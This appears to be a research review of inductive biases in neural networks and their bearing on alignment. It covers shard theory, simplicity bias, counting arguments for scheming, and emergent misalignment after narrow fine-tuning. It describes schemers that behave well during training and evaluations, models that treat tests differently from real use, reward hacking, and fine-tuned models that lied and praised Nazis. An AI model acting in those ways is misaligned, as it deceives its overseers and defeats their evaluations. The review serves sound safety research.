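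One reader of the agenda suggested starting from work by Schoen and colleagues, who trained models not to take covert actions in a narrow set of situations and then tested them in a wider set. Their method, deliberative alignment, has the model reason about written rules before it acts. The reader asked whether simply penalising covert actions would generalise as well, and whether the same training would work better before the reinforcement learning that might make a model scheme. These variants have the same goal but different training processes, so the wider test could show which has the better bias.

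The author studies these propensities because developers find it hard to train directly against scheming and against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. If training naturally favoured aligned policies, developers could rely on that bias where direct training fails. But a scheming model that behaves well in training could also behave well when its traits are evaluated. The evaluations are therefore most reliable for traits that a model has no reason to hide, and they provide only indirect evidence about scheming.

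### The case for human-like biases

Some researchers think that biases like those of human learners are a promising choice even before these tests. Most people grow up with at least some concern for others, so a machine that learned as people do might acquire similar values.

*Inductive Linguistic Biases* (2023) presents a modest version of the idea. Many social norms began as an earlier generation's best guesses about how to behave. Children share the biases behind those guesses, so they tend to guess the same way and learn the norms easily. An AI system with similar biases should also learn them easily. It would then be more likely to behave as intended when developers failed to mention something that seemed obvious to them.

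However, a system can correctly predict what people expect without being inclined to do it. Confidence tricksters, for example, are often very good at predicting what other people consider normal. Human biases also include prejudices that we wouldn't want a system to copy. And people often flatter each other, so a human-like learner might not choose true answers over welcome ones in the two-weight example.

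The AI researcher Quintin Pope told AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk research, that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values, as far as possible, by the same underlying process as humans. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises the account of this process that he developed with Turner. In their account, a friend's smile activates a person's reward circuitry, which strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. After many such events, friendship influences the person's decisions in its own right.

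Turner's essay builds on this account to argue against writing an objective that captures what people want and then training an AI to care about nothing else. People did not get their values that way. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting on values that past rewards shaped, not trying to maximise his future reward. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may give it treats for lifting its front paws. Turner concludes that developers should ask what each reward teaches the model, and need not find a reward that would be safe for the model to pursue at all costs.

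He supports this with an analogy from David Udell about raising children. Parents can reward behaviour in a small child that they would not want in an adult, because they know roughly how the child will develop. They do not try to design a childhood in which every incentive would be harmless if a brilliant child pursued it without limit. According to Udell, parents succeed because they understand children's inductive biases well.

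Critics of the analogy think that this overstates how much parents deliberately shape their children. Parents also pass on half their genes and usually raise a child in surroundings like those they grew up in, and children absorb much from watching adults who are not trying to teach them anything. One critic guessed that if someone paid parents to raise children who love playing the piano, perhaps 35% of the children would, compared with 3% otherwise. That would multiply the odds by about 17, but most of the children would still not love the piano. These guesses illustrate how deliberate training can have a large effect without being the main reason that children resemble their parents.

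A defender of the analogy replied that understanding a child's biases mostly means making good everyday predictions. If a boy scowls while agreeing to clean his room, his parent can predict that he may do it today for a snack but probably won't once nobody is there to reward or punish him. The defender conceded that deliberate parenting may not be the main factor, but pointed out that AI developers also choose the reward system and the learning process, which genes largely determine in a child.

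That reply makes the developers' task harder, because parents start with a learner that already works. In the discussion *nature less than nurture for ais*, a sceptic imagines raising a rock in a loving family, where it just sits. A loving home affects a learner only if something turns events in the home into rewards or errors. The sceptic adds that even some children do not learn to get on with their peers. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has also suggested looking to caregivers for ways to align a robot's goals, and the same objection applies to any such suggestion that leaves out the learner.

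The parenting analogy supports predictability and control more than it supports human biases as such. If parents do well because they can predict how a child will generalise, developers could do just as well with a very unhuman learner they understood equally well. The defender also predicted that someone with secret control over a person's rewards could teach that person to care about creatures that eat babies, probably within a week. This prediction is untested. If it is right, the human learner is easy to shape, but it amplifies the aims of whoever shapes it.

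### Built-in steering in the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has tried to explain what in the human brain produces social motives. His theory, described in an essay in the magazine Asterisk, divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and hippocampus, and a steering subsystem, made up mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem begins with almost no useful knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, which is mostly fixed by evolution, produces innate reactions and the signals that train the learning subsystem.

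Evolution could not have built in a reaction to, say, the respect of a colleague, because the concept of a colleague forms only through experience. Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors connect learned concepts to innate reactions. Each one learns to predict a particular innate reaction from the activity of the learning subsystem. Laughter, for example, may begin as an innate response to slight danger in a safe setting, such as tickling. As a child grows, a Thought Assessor learns which other situations bring on the same response, eventually including jokes.

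If Byrnes is right, the human bias towards particular kinds of conduct lies mostly in the training signals. Byrnes notes that squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception, although their learning subsystems have largely the same structure. An AI system with a brain-like network but no comparable signals would therefore lack much of what leads people to care about each other. The deception example also suggests that the signals did not evolve purely to make people good.

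Some biological evidence supports the theory. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution put most of its detailed instructions there. Young songbirds have dopamine neurons that respond to how closely a note matches the song they are learning, so a reward can depend on a learned memory. Asterisk nevertheless calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and says it has little to offer AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, which Byrnes doubts.

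Language models also lack a separation between beliefs and desires that Byrnes considers important. In a 2026 post, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he points out that people feel compassion when they merely believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward must respond to learned beliefs. If developers rewarded a language model according to a reading of its internal activations, training could change the activations until the reading was no longer accurate. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids the most direct form of this problem because it stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently, so a reward does not directly rewrite the belief that triggered it.

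He does not think this makes people reliably good, and describes human social instincts as "not so robustly prosocial" in practice. The separation also leaves other ways to fail. If a system with brain-like steering happened upon a way of deceiving people that its reward did not detect, and the deception led to reward, the system would learn to do it more often.

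## Does the preference of neural networks for simple functions favour good behaviour?

The best-documented inductive bias of neural networks is simplicity bias, a tendency to fit the training data with a simple function. If some dots lie roughly along a line, a network is much more likely to learn the line than an elaborate curve through the same dots. This tendency helps explain why a network with far more weights than training examples can generalise. Whether it favours good behaviour depends on which behaviour is simpler. For example, it favours honesty if honest behaviour has a shorter description than dishonest behaviour that fits the same data, and dishonesty if the dishonest behaviour has the shorter description.

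### A bound on complex functions

A standard measure of a function's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can calculate K(f) for every function, so experiments use stand-ins such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how well a list of the function's outputs compresses.

Suppose we fill a network with random weights and look at which function it computes. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, finds that the probability P(f) of getting a particular function f roughly obeys

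P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)),

where a is a number that depends on the network. When a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have. This is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare.

Mingard studies the bound on Boolean functions, which turn a list of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. With seven inputs there are 2⁷ = 128 possible lists, and therefore 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. If we repeatedly drew new weights for a network with no bias towards particular functions, it would practically never compute the same function twice. Under the bound, almost all the functions that repeat will be simple.

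The strength of the bias depends on how widely the initial weights vary. With a small variance, a is 1, but a large variance puts the network in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. In that regime, a falls below 1 and the network generalises poorly.

A rough count shows why. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so if each has a weight of 2^(−aK), their total weight is 2^((1−a)K). When a is 1, this total is the same for every K, even though there are far more complex functions than simple ones. When a is 0.5, the functions of complexity 100 have a total weight of 2⁵⁰, against 2¹⁰ for those of complexity 20, or about a trillion times as much. A network that fits its training data is then very likely to do so with a complex function that behaves arbitrarily on new inputs. In the extreme case of an infinitely deep chaotic network with a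 common type of unit, Mingard finds that every function is equally likely, which matches the uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorem.

The bound describes networks before training. Mingard reports that its predictions also hold for networks trained with standard optimisers, and that training very wide networks approximates Bayesian inference. The approximation fails when a network learns new internal features, as large language models do.

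If the approximation holds, we can estimate how the simplicity bias affects the odds of learning the intended behaviour. Suppose that the intended behaviour takes 10 more bits to describe than a rival that fits the data equally well, and that both probabilities are close to the bound. The odds of learning the intended behaviour are then about 1 to 1,000 if a is 1, and about 1 to 32 if a is 0.5. If the intended behaviour is 10 bits shorter instead, these odds are reversed. A stronger simplicity bias therefore makes the outcome more certain, whichever behaviour is simpler.

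In the two-weight program, truth and flattery were equally simple, since each was a single input. In real conversations, flattery is often simpler. An assistant can flatter users by repeating opinions they have just stated, but it needs a lot of knowledge to tell whether those opinions are true. A pretrained model already has much of this knowledge, which should reduce this difference in simplicity but may not eliminate it.

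Mingard also finds that the probabilities of functions follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most probable function is about a tenth as probable as the first, and proves that efficient learning requires a distribution like this. The law describes how concentrated the probability is, but not which functions are most probable. Two networks could follow it equally well even if honest behaviour ranked near the top for one and far down for the other.

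### Tasks that need a weaker bias

A preference for simplicity does not suit every task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of this preference by changing the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. Earlier work had traced much of the simplicity bias of standard networks to the usual choice, ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

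They replaced ReLU with a curve of about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained the weights of a small network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to reduce the network's error on held-out data. Each round started from new random weights, which kept the curve from suiting only one network. They measured the complexity of a trained network by adding up how much its output rose and fell along straight lines between training examples.

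For classifying images, ReLU was close to the best choice, and curves that started as ReLU ended up very similar to GeLU, a smoothed version that many language models use. But when the network had to predict the class of the same images as a number, new curves gave clearly better accuracy, and more complex functions did better. On 16 tabular datasets, the best level of complexity varied. It was low for one on credit-card defaults and higher for some others.

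One of their experiments closely resembles the problem of truth and flattery. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of an object, and either half was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph gave the right answer, it did no better than guessing. Teney and colleagues then learned one curve to favour digits and another to favour photographs, and each made the network rely more on the intended half. With enough training, though, the network went back to relying mainly on simpler features.

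Simplicity bias therefore helped if the developers wanted a digit classifier and hurt if they wanted a photograph classifier. To find the curve that favours photographs, Teney and colleagues needed held-out images in which only the photograph predicted the label. Developers who have such images could remove the ambiguity by adding them to the training data, so learning a bias in this way is most useful if it carries over to later tasks that lack such data. Nobody has shown that this happens for conduct, though there is some evidence for arithmetic-like problems, where one curve learned on 22 tasks together raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

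### Transformers and delayed generalisation

The networks in these experiments were small and had no attention heads. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to transformers by replacing the non-linear functions in the attention and MLP layers with adjustable curves. They tuned the curves on held-out data, froze them, and trained new models from scratch.

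The gains were large on simple algorithmic tasks. Transformers with tuned curves learned decimal addition two to three times as fast as standard ones, and results on several tasks depended much less on the random seed. But the curves were specialised. A version tuned for memorising pairs of numbers beat the standard design by 43 percentage points on that task after a fixed number of training steps, and scored 15 points below it on copying a sequence. The gains on English text and computer code were small but consistent, and they carried over better between datasets.

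These results suggest that the standard transformer is a reasonable compromise for language, though not necessarily the best design for any one task. They also show that small changes inside attention and MLP layers can alter what a model learns easily. The tasks were things like addition and predicting text, so the results cannot show which changes would make a model more honest.

A bias can also affect when a network finds a solution without changing the solution much. Singh and colleagues studied grokking, or delayed generalisation, in one-layer transformers that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The networks generalised earliest with layer normalisation only on the MLP layer's inputs. Without this normalisation, the MLP layer used the overall size of its inputs as a shortcut, but did so less as the network began to generalise. A higher learning rate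 or stronger weight decay also made the networks generalise earlier.

Normalisation did not always help. When Singh and colleagues applied it only to the inputs that determine which positions the network attends to, the network failed to generalise within 10,000 passes through the data. Their main variants, however, all learned the same kind of periodic representation of numbers. If training had stopped early, some would have appeared only to memorise the data and others to have learned successfully. Comparing two biases after a fixed amount of training can therefore make a difference in speed look like a difference in what the network eventually learns.

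Relating such properties to a network's behaviour is much harder. In a review of papers on the biases of gradient descent, Quintin Pope discusses the closely related preference for low-frequency functions, whose outputs change slowly as their inputs change. He writes that ranking functions by frequency is easy, but that it is difficult to say which of them would make a network like geese more. He was also surprised to learn that a different activation function can remove this preference, and that the resulting network performs as well or better on some tasks. He wanted to see the same test on a realistic language model, to find out whether enough training data would eliminate the difference.

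### The argument from the number of possible goals

The dispute about simplicity and alignment is mainly about scheming. In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger said that the field does not understand the inductive biases of machine learning very well. He separately analysed the case where the result of training depends heavily on the order in which a model learns things and the case where it depends little on that order. In the second case, we can compare the possible final models and ask which one training is most likely to produce.

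The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, examines arguments of this sort. The simplest of them, the counting argument, runs as follows:

1. A model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward in training.
2. A scheming model can have almost any long-term goal, because it behaves well in training as a means to that goal.
3. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming than to sincere good behaviour.
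4. Unless something else about training favours sincere models, we should expect it to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument, which is only that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious attention.

Hubinger's simplicity argument is that if almost any goal can motivate scheming, some of those goals are probably simpler than the intended one. Training that favours simple models can then produce a schemer with a very simple goal, whereas a sincere model must have a goal like following instructions honestly and helpfully.

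Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but he thinks the advantage may be tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million weights, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the advantage, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it. A schemer and an honest model therefore both need to represent honesty, and they differ only in which concept guides their actions.

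If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can identify any one of them. If each weight stores one bit, pointing to the intended goal instead of the simplest one takes at most about 50 extra weights, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith is most persuaded by the idea that a simpler algorithm frees weights for other uses, and in that case 50 weights out of a trillion hardly matter. But if every extra bit halved the probability of a solution, 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Experiments on Boolean functions cannot settle which account is closer to the truth for a language model's goals.

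Carlsmith raises another doubt about applying simplicity bias to goals. A learner that expects simple patterns predicts well because patterns in the world tend to be simple. A goal does not describe the world, so on most views of ethics a simple goal is no more likely to be correct than a complex one. So the success of simplicity bias in prediction is weak evidence that training favours simple goals, and no evidence that simple goals are good.

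The argument also has an odd implication. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training that selected strongly for simplicity regardless of the path it took would produce a hydrogen-maximising schemer, even if the training tasks were all about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this and finds it more natural to expect goals with some connection to the training tasks. But that expectation also favours the intended goal, since training is full of references to it.

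### The reply from overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) answer the counting argument with a parody. Networks must compute fairly specific functions to generalise, whereas networks that only memorise their training data can do anything on new inputs. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that training almost always produces networks that memorise.

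Their example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The network is trained on 992 pairs, and a function that fits those could still return any of the possible sums for each of the other 99,999,008 pairs. Nearly all such functions get almost every new sum wrong, but real networks learn to add.

Training tends to avoid functions that generalise badly, even though networks can represent them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks with an added reward for failing on held-out data. The networks reached near-perfect accuracy on the training data but did no better than chance elsewhere. Their weights were often close to those of networks that generalised well, so ordinary training passes near many bad solutions and still ends at a good one.

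Belrose and Pope object to reasoning from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. Its answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Dividing them into "the model schemes" and "it does not" gives a 50% chance of scheming, while counting goals gives nearly 100%. They would rather ask which behaviours the training data illustrate, and they think talk of a model's goals is only a way of summarising its behaviour. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

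In the discussion of the essay, Steven Byrnes objected that the parody counts the wrong things. Following Hubinger, he argued that we should count the ways of specifying each function, and that simple functions can be specified in more ways. Suppose a program is a string of 20 bits. A function that needs 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs compute it. A function that needs 12 leaves 8 free, so 2⁸ = 256 programs compute it. The simpler function therefore has 128 times as many programs.

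If we count programs, a function that needs K bits has a share of 2^(−K), which is the same rule as the bound with a = 1. Addition gets a far larger share than memorisation, because a list of arbitrary answers takes many bits to specify. This answers the parody, since someone who counts programs can expect networks to generalise and still worry about schemers.

Belrose replied that she was counting functions rather than programs, and that the theory of program length is the wrong formalism for neural networks. The relevant comparison is between the number of weight settings that produce sincere behaviour and the number that produce scheming, and nobody can yet count either for a large model. Counting programs therefore defends the counting argument against the charge that it is absurd, but doesn't show that its conclusion is true.

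In a video game experiment, an agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run right, and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, although countless strange rules would still have fitted the data. One participant in the discussion took this as a sign that networks prefer reasonably simple rules, and that a few informative examples can make the intended rule the simplest one that fits.

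Byrnes thinks scheming is different because a schemer gives the right answer in every informative example, so adding more of them does not rule out its goal. But he accepts that this reasoning applies only to a model that understands its situation and can plan a deception, which the game-playing agent could not do. He is unsure how well it describes present language models. If scheming is ruled out for other reasons, he agrees that counting goals provides negligible evidence of danger.

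The dispute then depends on what training favours, since the counting argument allows for exceptions. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, includes the same allowance in its general definition: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". Belrose and Pope offer some reasons to expect models that don't scheme. They say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. They also say that a preference for slowly changing functions makes a model less likely to turn suddenly on its developers after a subtle cue. Carlsmith responded that evidence of this kind deserves its own direct defence, because it could matter even to someone worried by the counting argument.

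### Short programs and fast ones

The claim about shallow networks is more about how much computation a function takes than how long its description is. A short program can be slower than a long one. A few lines of code can add any two numbers digit by digit, but they take several steps each time. A table of 100 million sums is far longer, but looking up an entry takes one step.

Carlsmith describes schemers as favoured by a bias towards simplicity but disfavoured by a bias towards speed. A schemer can have a simple goal, but it also has to reason about why good behaviour serves that goal and when to stop behaving well. An honest model can skip this reasoning. Byrnes similarly points out that deception requires keeping track of both the truth and the false story, though he suspects that this evidence against scheming may be extremely weak.

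Transformers can do only limited computation for each token, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers. The limit is looser for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, since each new token gives them another pass. A schemer may also need little extra reasoning, because a capable model already thinks about its situation for ordinary tasks, and a schemer could reuse much of that thinking. But the extra reasoning may also need extra weights, as Carlsmith notes, which would reduce the schemer's advantage in simplicity.

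A bias towards speed would not favour good behaviour in general. Echoing a user's opinion takes less computation than checking it, so the same pressure that discourages elaborate deception could encourage sycophancy. It could also favour memorised answers over reasoning that works for new questions. Developers might therefore want a stronger speed bias if they worry more about scheming than about sycophancy.

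### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. If a program in one language can translate programs from another, the lengths of a function's shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. Theorists often ignore this constant because it does not grow with the complexity of the function. But it could easily be several hundred bits, and the difference between a schemer's goal and the intended one may be 50 bits or fewer, so changing the language could change which goal is simpler.

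The functions that are simple for a network can differ sharply from those that are simple to write as a program. Mingard proves that a simplified type of network corresponds exactly to logical formulas made of conditions joined by "or", where each condition joins some inputs, or their negations, by "and". These networks strongly favour functions with short formulas, and weight decay strengthens this preference.

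The parity function, which returns 1 when the number of ones in a list is odd, is simple in a programming language but extremely complex for a neural network. A programmer can write it in one line, but a formula of this kind with seven inputs needs a separate condition for each of the 64 lists with an odd number of ones. Networks generalise badly on parity.

The connection between simplicity and probability could also be true merely by definition. Given any distribution over functions, we can invent a language that gives short names to the probable ones. Carlsmith suspects that the theory behind the bound may amount to little more than this, although he acknowledges that Mingard disagrees. He finds the experiments more informative, because Lempel-Ziv complexity is defined independently of the network, and simple functions still turned out to be more probable.

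The difficulty for Hubinger's argument is that a goal that looks simple in English or in a programming language may not be simple for the model. Carlsmith observes that people probably find the concept of a threat simpler than that of hydrogen because threats mattered more to their ancestors. Helpfulness may likewise be an unusually easy goal for a language model to adopt if it was trained on human writing and then rewarded for being helpful. But training makes reward just as prominent, so seeking reward could become easy too. Bad behaviour can also be easy to learn. In some fine-tuned language models, broad misbehaviour is easier to learn than the narrow misbehaviour in the training examples.

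One of Belrose and Pope's main objections is that "simple" is ambiguous, but the same ambiguity weakens their argument from slowly changing functions. Whether a function changes slowly depends on which inputs count as close together. A message from a test and a message from a real user may differ by only a few words, so a model that treats them very differently changes its behaviour sharply if we measure distance in words. But if the model's internal activations already separate tests from real use by a wide margin, its later layers can produce the same change in behaviour with a smooth function of those activations.

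## Why does fine-tuning on narrow bad examples change behaviour so broadly?

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment in which a model learned far more bad behaviour than its training examples contained. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code. In each example the assistant replied with code that had a security flaw the user had not asked for, and gave no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in conversations unrelated to code, the model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice.

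The main test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. A second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and separately for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Betley and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and the misaligned models' accuracy dropped to 47.4%.

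Two controls helped isolate the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes apparently did not either, which suggested that the assistant's implied intent mattered more than the code itself. Dubiński and colleagues have since weakened the second result, finding that GPT-4.1 does misbehave after the educational training if the test questions include cues from the training prompts.

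*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues surveyed experts before publishing, and that the responses showed the effect was highly unexpected. This supports the premise that no known theory connects a training choice with the behaviour it produces.

### Replications and their rates

OpenAI researchers soon showed that the effect does not depend on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and no set of correct answers did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

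Wang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written answer, so the broad change in behaviour must be easy to specify. They suggest that training may draw on something already present in the model.

Larger and newer models are not generally immune. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, with secure code as the control. Alignment scores fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

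The widest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, they replace the single misalignment rate with eight behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy, and discard any test question on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. If a model shows a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, they report the shift

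Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that fine-tuning used up. A rise from 20% to 60%, for instance, gives a shift of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
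| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Model size does not explain these differences. The two newest models changed least, although for Qwen3.8-27B this may be because its unusual architecture kept LoRA from adapting much of the network. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination with only one random seed, so small gaps between models mean little.

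Their results also show how much the measured misalignment rate depends on the questions asked. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' original questions, while training on wrong financial advice produced 0.18. Yet the models trained on insecure code became more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18.

Not everyone agrees that such changes are broad. One commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* argued that the misalignment it reported crossed topics but stayed within a fairly narrow domain, requests for open-ended advice. On this view, the results show how hard it is for misalignment to cross domains. The shifts in discrimination and deception are some evidence against this view, since the tests for them are not requests for advice.

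### Two solutions that fit the same examples

A model that is malicious only when it writes code fits the insecure-code examples as well as one that is malicious about everything. The examples don't favour either model, so emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning produces the broadly malicious one, measures the inductive bias of training.

Owain Evans, whose team discovered the effect, told Qureshi (2026) that his leading hypothesis is that a chat model simulates an assistant with a certain personality, and fine-tuning changes that personality to match the examples. Pretraining text hardly ever describes a character who sneaks flaws into Python code but is otherwise honest and kind, while generally malicious characters are much more common there.

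Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose the model starts with a 99.9% probability that the assistant is good, 0.09% that it is malicious in general, and 0.01% that it is malicious only about code. Suppose also that a good assistant would write a given insecure answer 1% of the time, while either malicious one always would. After three such answers, the probability that the assistant is good falls to about 0.1%, while the probability that it is malicious in general rises to about 90%, and that it is malicious only about code to about 10%. The ratio between the two malicious possibilities is still 9 to 1, and further insecure answers can't change it because both kinds of malicious assistant are equally likely to write them.

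These numbers are invented. Evans says that nobody has a full explanation. He points out that neural networks can learn very specific, almost memorised behaviours, so they should be able to learn the narrow solution.

### Why the narrow solution is hard to learn

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the efficiency and stability of the broad and narrow solutions. Soligo's team found the broad solution much easier to reach, according to the summary by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). Hao and Andrews add in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026) that the broad solution consistently had the lower loss, even though the training set was narrow.

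A variant of the two-weight program shows how a broad solution can be more efficient. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad medical advice is 10g + n, and its tendency to give bad answers on any other subject is 10g. The weight g controls a general trait that the model can already express strongly, so a small change in g has a large effect. The weight n affects only medical advice. Both weights start at zero, and the training examples are all medical, with a target of 2.

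Gradient descent finds the solution closest to the starting point, which is g = 20/101, or about 0.198, and n = 2/101, or about 0.02. The tendency to give bad answers on other subjects is then 1.98, almost as high as in medicine. The narrow solution, with g = 0 and n = 2, fits the examples just as well but is ten times as far away. If the weights can move only 0.2 in total, training g and n together reaches a loss of almost zero, while training n alone leaves a loss of about 1.6.

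A solution is more stable if disturbing its weights raises the training loss less. This example cannot illustrate stability, because in a linear model with this loss, a given disturbance raises the loss by the same amount at every exact solution.

To obtain the narrow solution, developers have to add information about the other subjects. A KL penalty does this by charging the model for departing from its original behaviour on them. One common form is

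KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

where q(x) is the original model's probability of an output x, p(x) is the new model's, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. If the original model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the new one 20%, the penalty is 0.8·log(0.8/0.99) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.01), or about 0.43 with natural logarithms. It is zero if nothing has changed. In the example with g and n, a penalty on any change outside medicine leaves g = 0 and n = 2 as the only solution without cost. Zhang and colleagues connect Soligo and colleagues' findings on KL penalties with their own view that models overgeneralise when the fine-tuning data don't show them where to stop.

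Ordinary adjustments to training don't seem to help. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules, hoping that some runs would turn out less harmful. They compared pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. With more than 200 test questions, the largest difference in alignment score between such runs was about 2 to 5 points out of 100. The better a run fitted the bad examples, the worse it usually behaved elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.84 between training loss and alignment on the largest set of harmfulness questions. The experiment covered one model and one dataset, so other methods might still keep the bad behaviour to financial advice without using information about other subjects.

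### Features for bad characters

If fine-tuning works by strengthening a general trait, that trait should be visible inside the model. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning on bad data and kept the 1,000 that rose most. They then used each one as a steering vector, adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o, and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

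The most powerful of the ten features activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model made the model answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. In the main experiments, its activation perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. Several other features activate on sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

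Their explanation is that the model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them bad. A bad character is more likely to give bad medical advice, so strengthening such a character lowers the training loss, and this also strengthens the character's other habits. The toxic persona feature would then have the role of g in the example above. In some of the reasoning models, the written reasoning before the answer included a name for the new role, such as "bad boy persona" in a model trained to write insecure code.

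However, no single variable seems to control all bad behaviour. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice more often gave users harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues found similar variety among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original eight questions. In a typical pair, the two models' shifts on the behaviour that differed most were 0.28 apart, four times what sampling noise would produce.

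Other internal signs have been less reliable. Edward Turner and colleagues reported that the LoRA weights abruptly changed direction as misalignment set in. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and saw a sudden change around step 200, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour.

### What the original model and the data contribute

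Zhang and colleagues see the persona account as more a high-level description than a mechanism, and look for an explanation in how the model represents prompts. A fine-tuned model misbehaves much more on some questions than on others, which a general trait alone would not explain.

Part of the variation across questions was there before fine-tuning. On the larger question sets, questions that drew more harmful answers from the pretrained model also tended to draw more from the misaligned model, with an average correlation of about 0.3. The original model's activations on a question, recorded before any fine-tuning, predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. The fine-tuning data must account for some of the rest, since different datasets produce different patterns of misbehaviour from the same starting model.

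They also measured how fine-tuning shifts the model's activations on each prompt,

shift = activations after fine-tuning − activations before.

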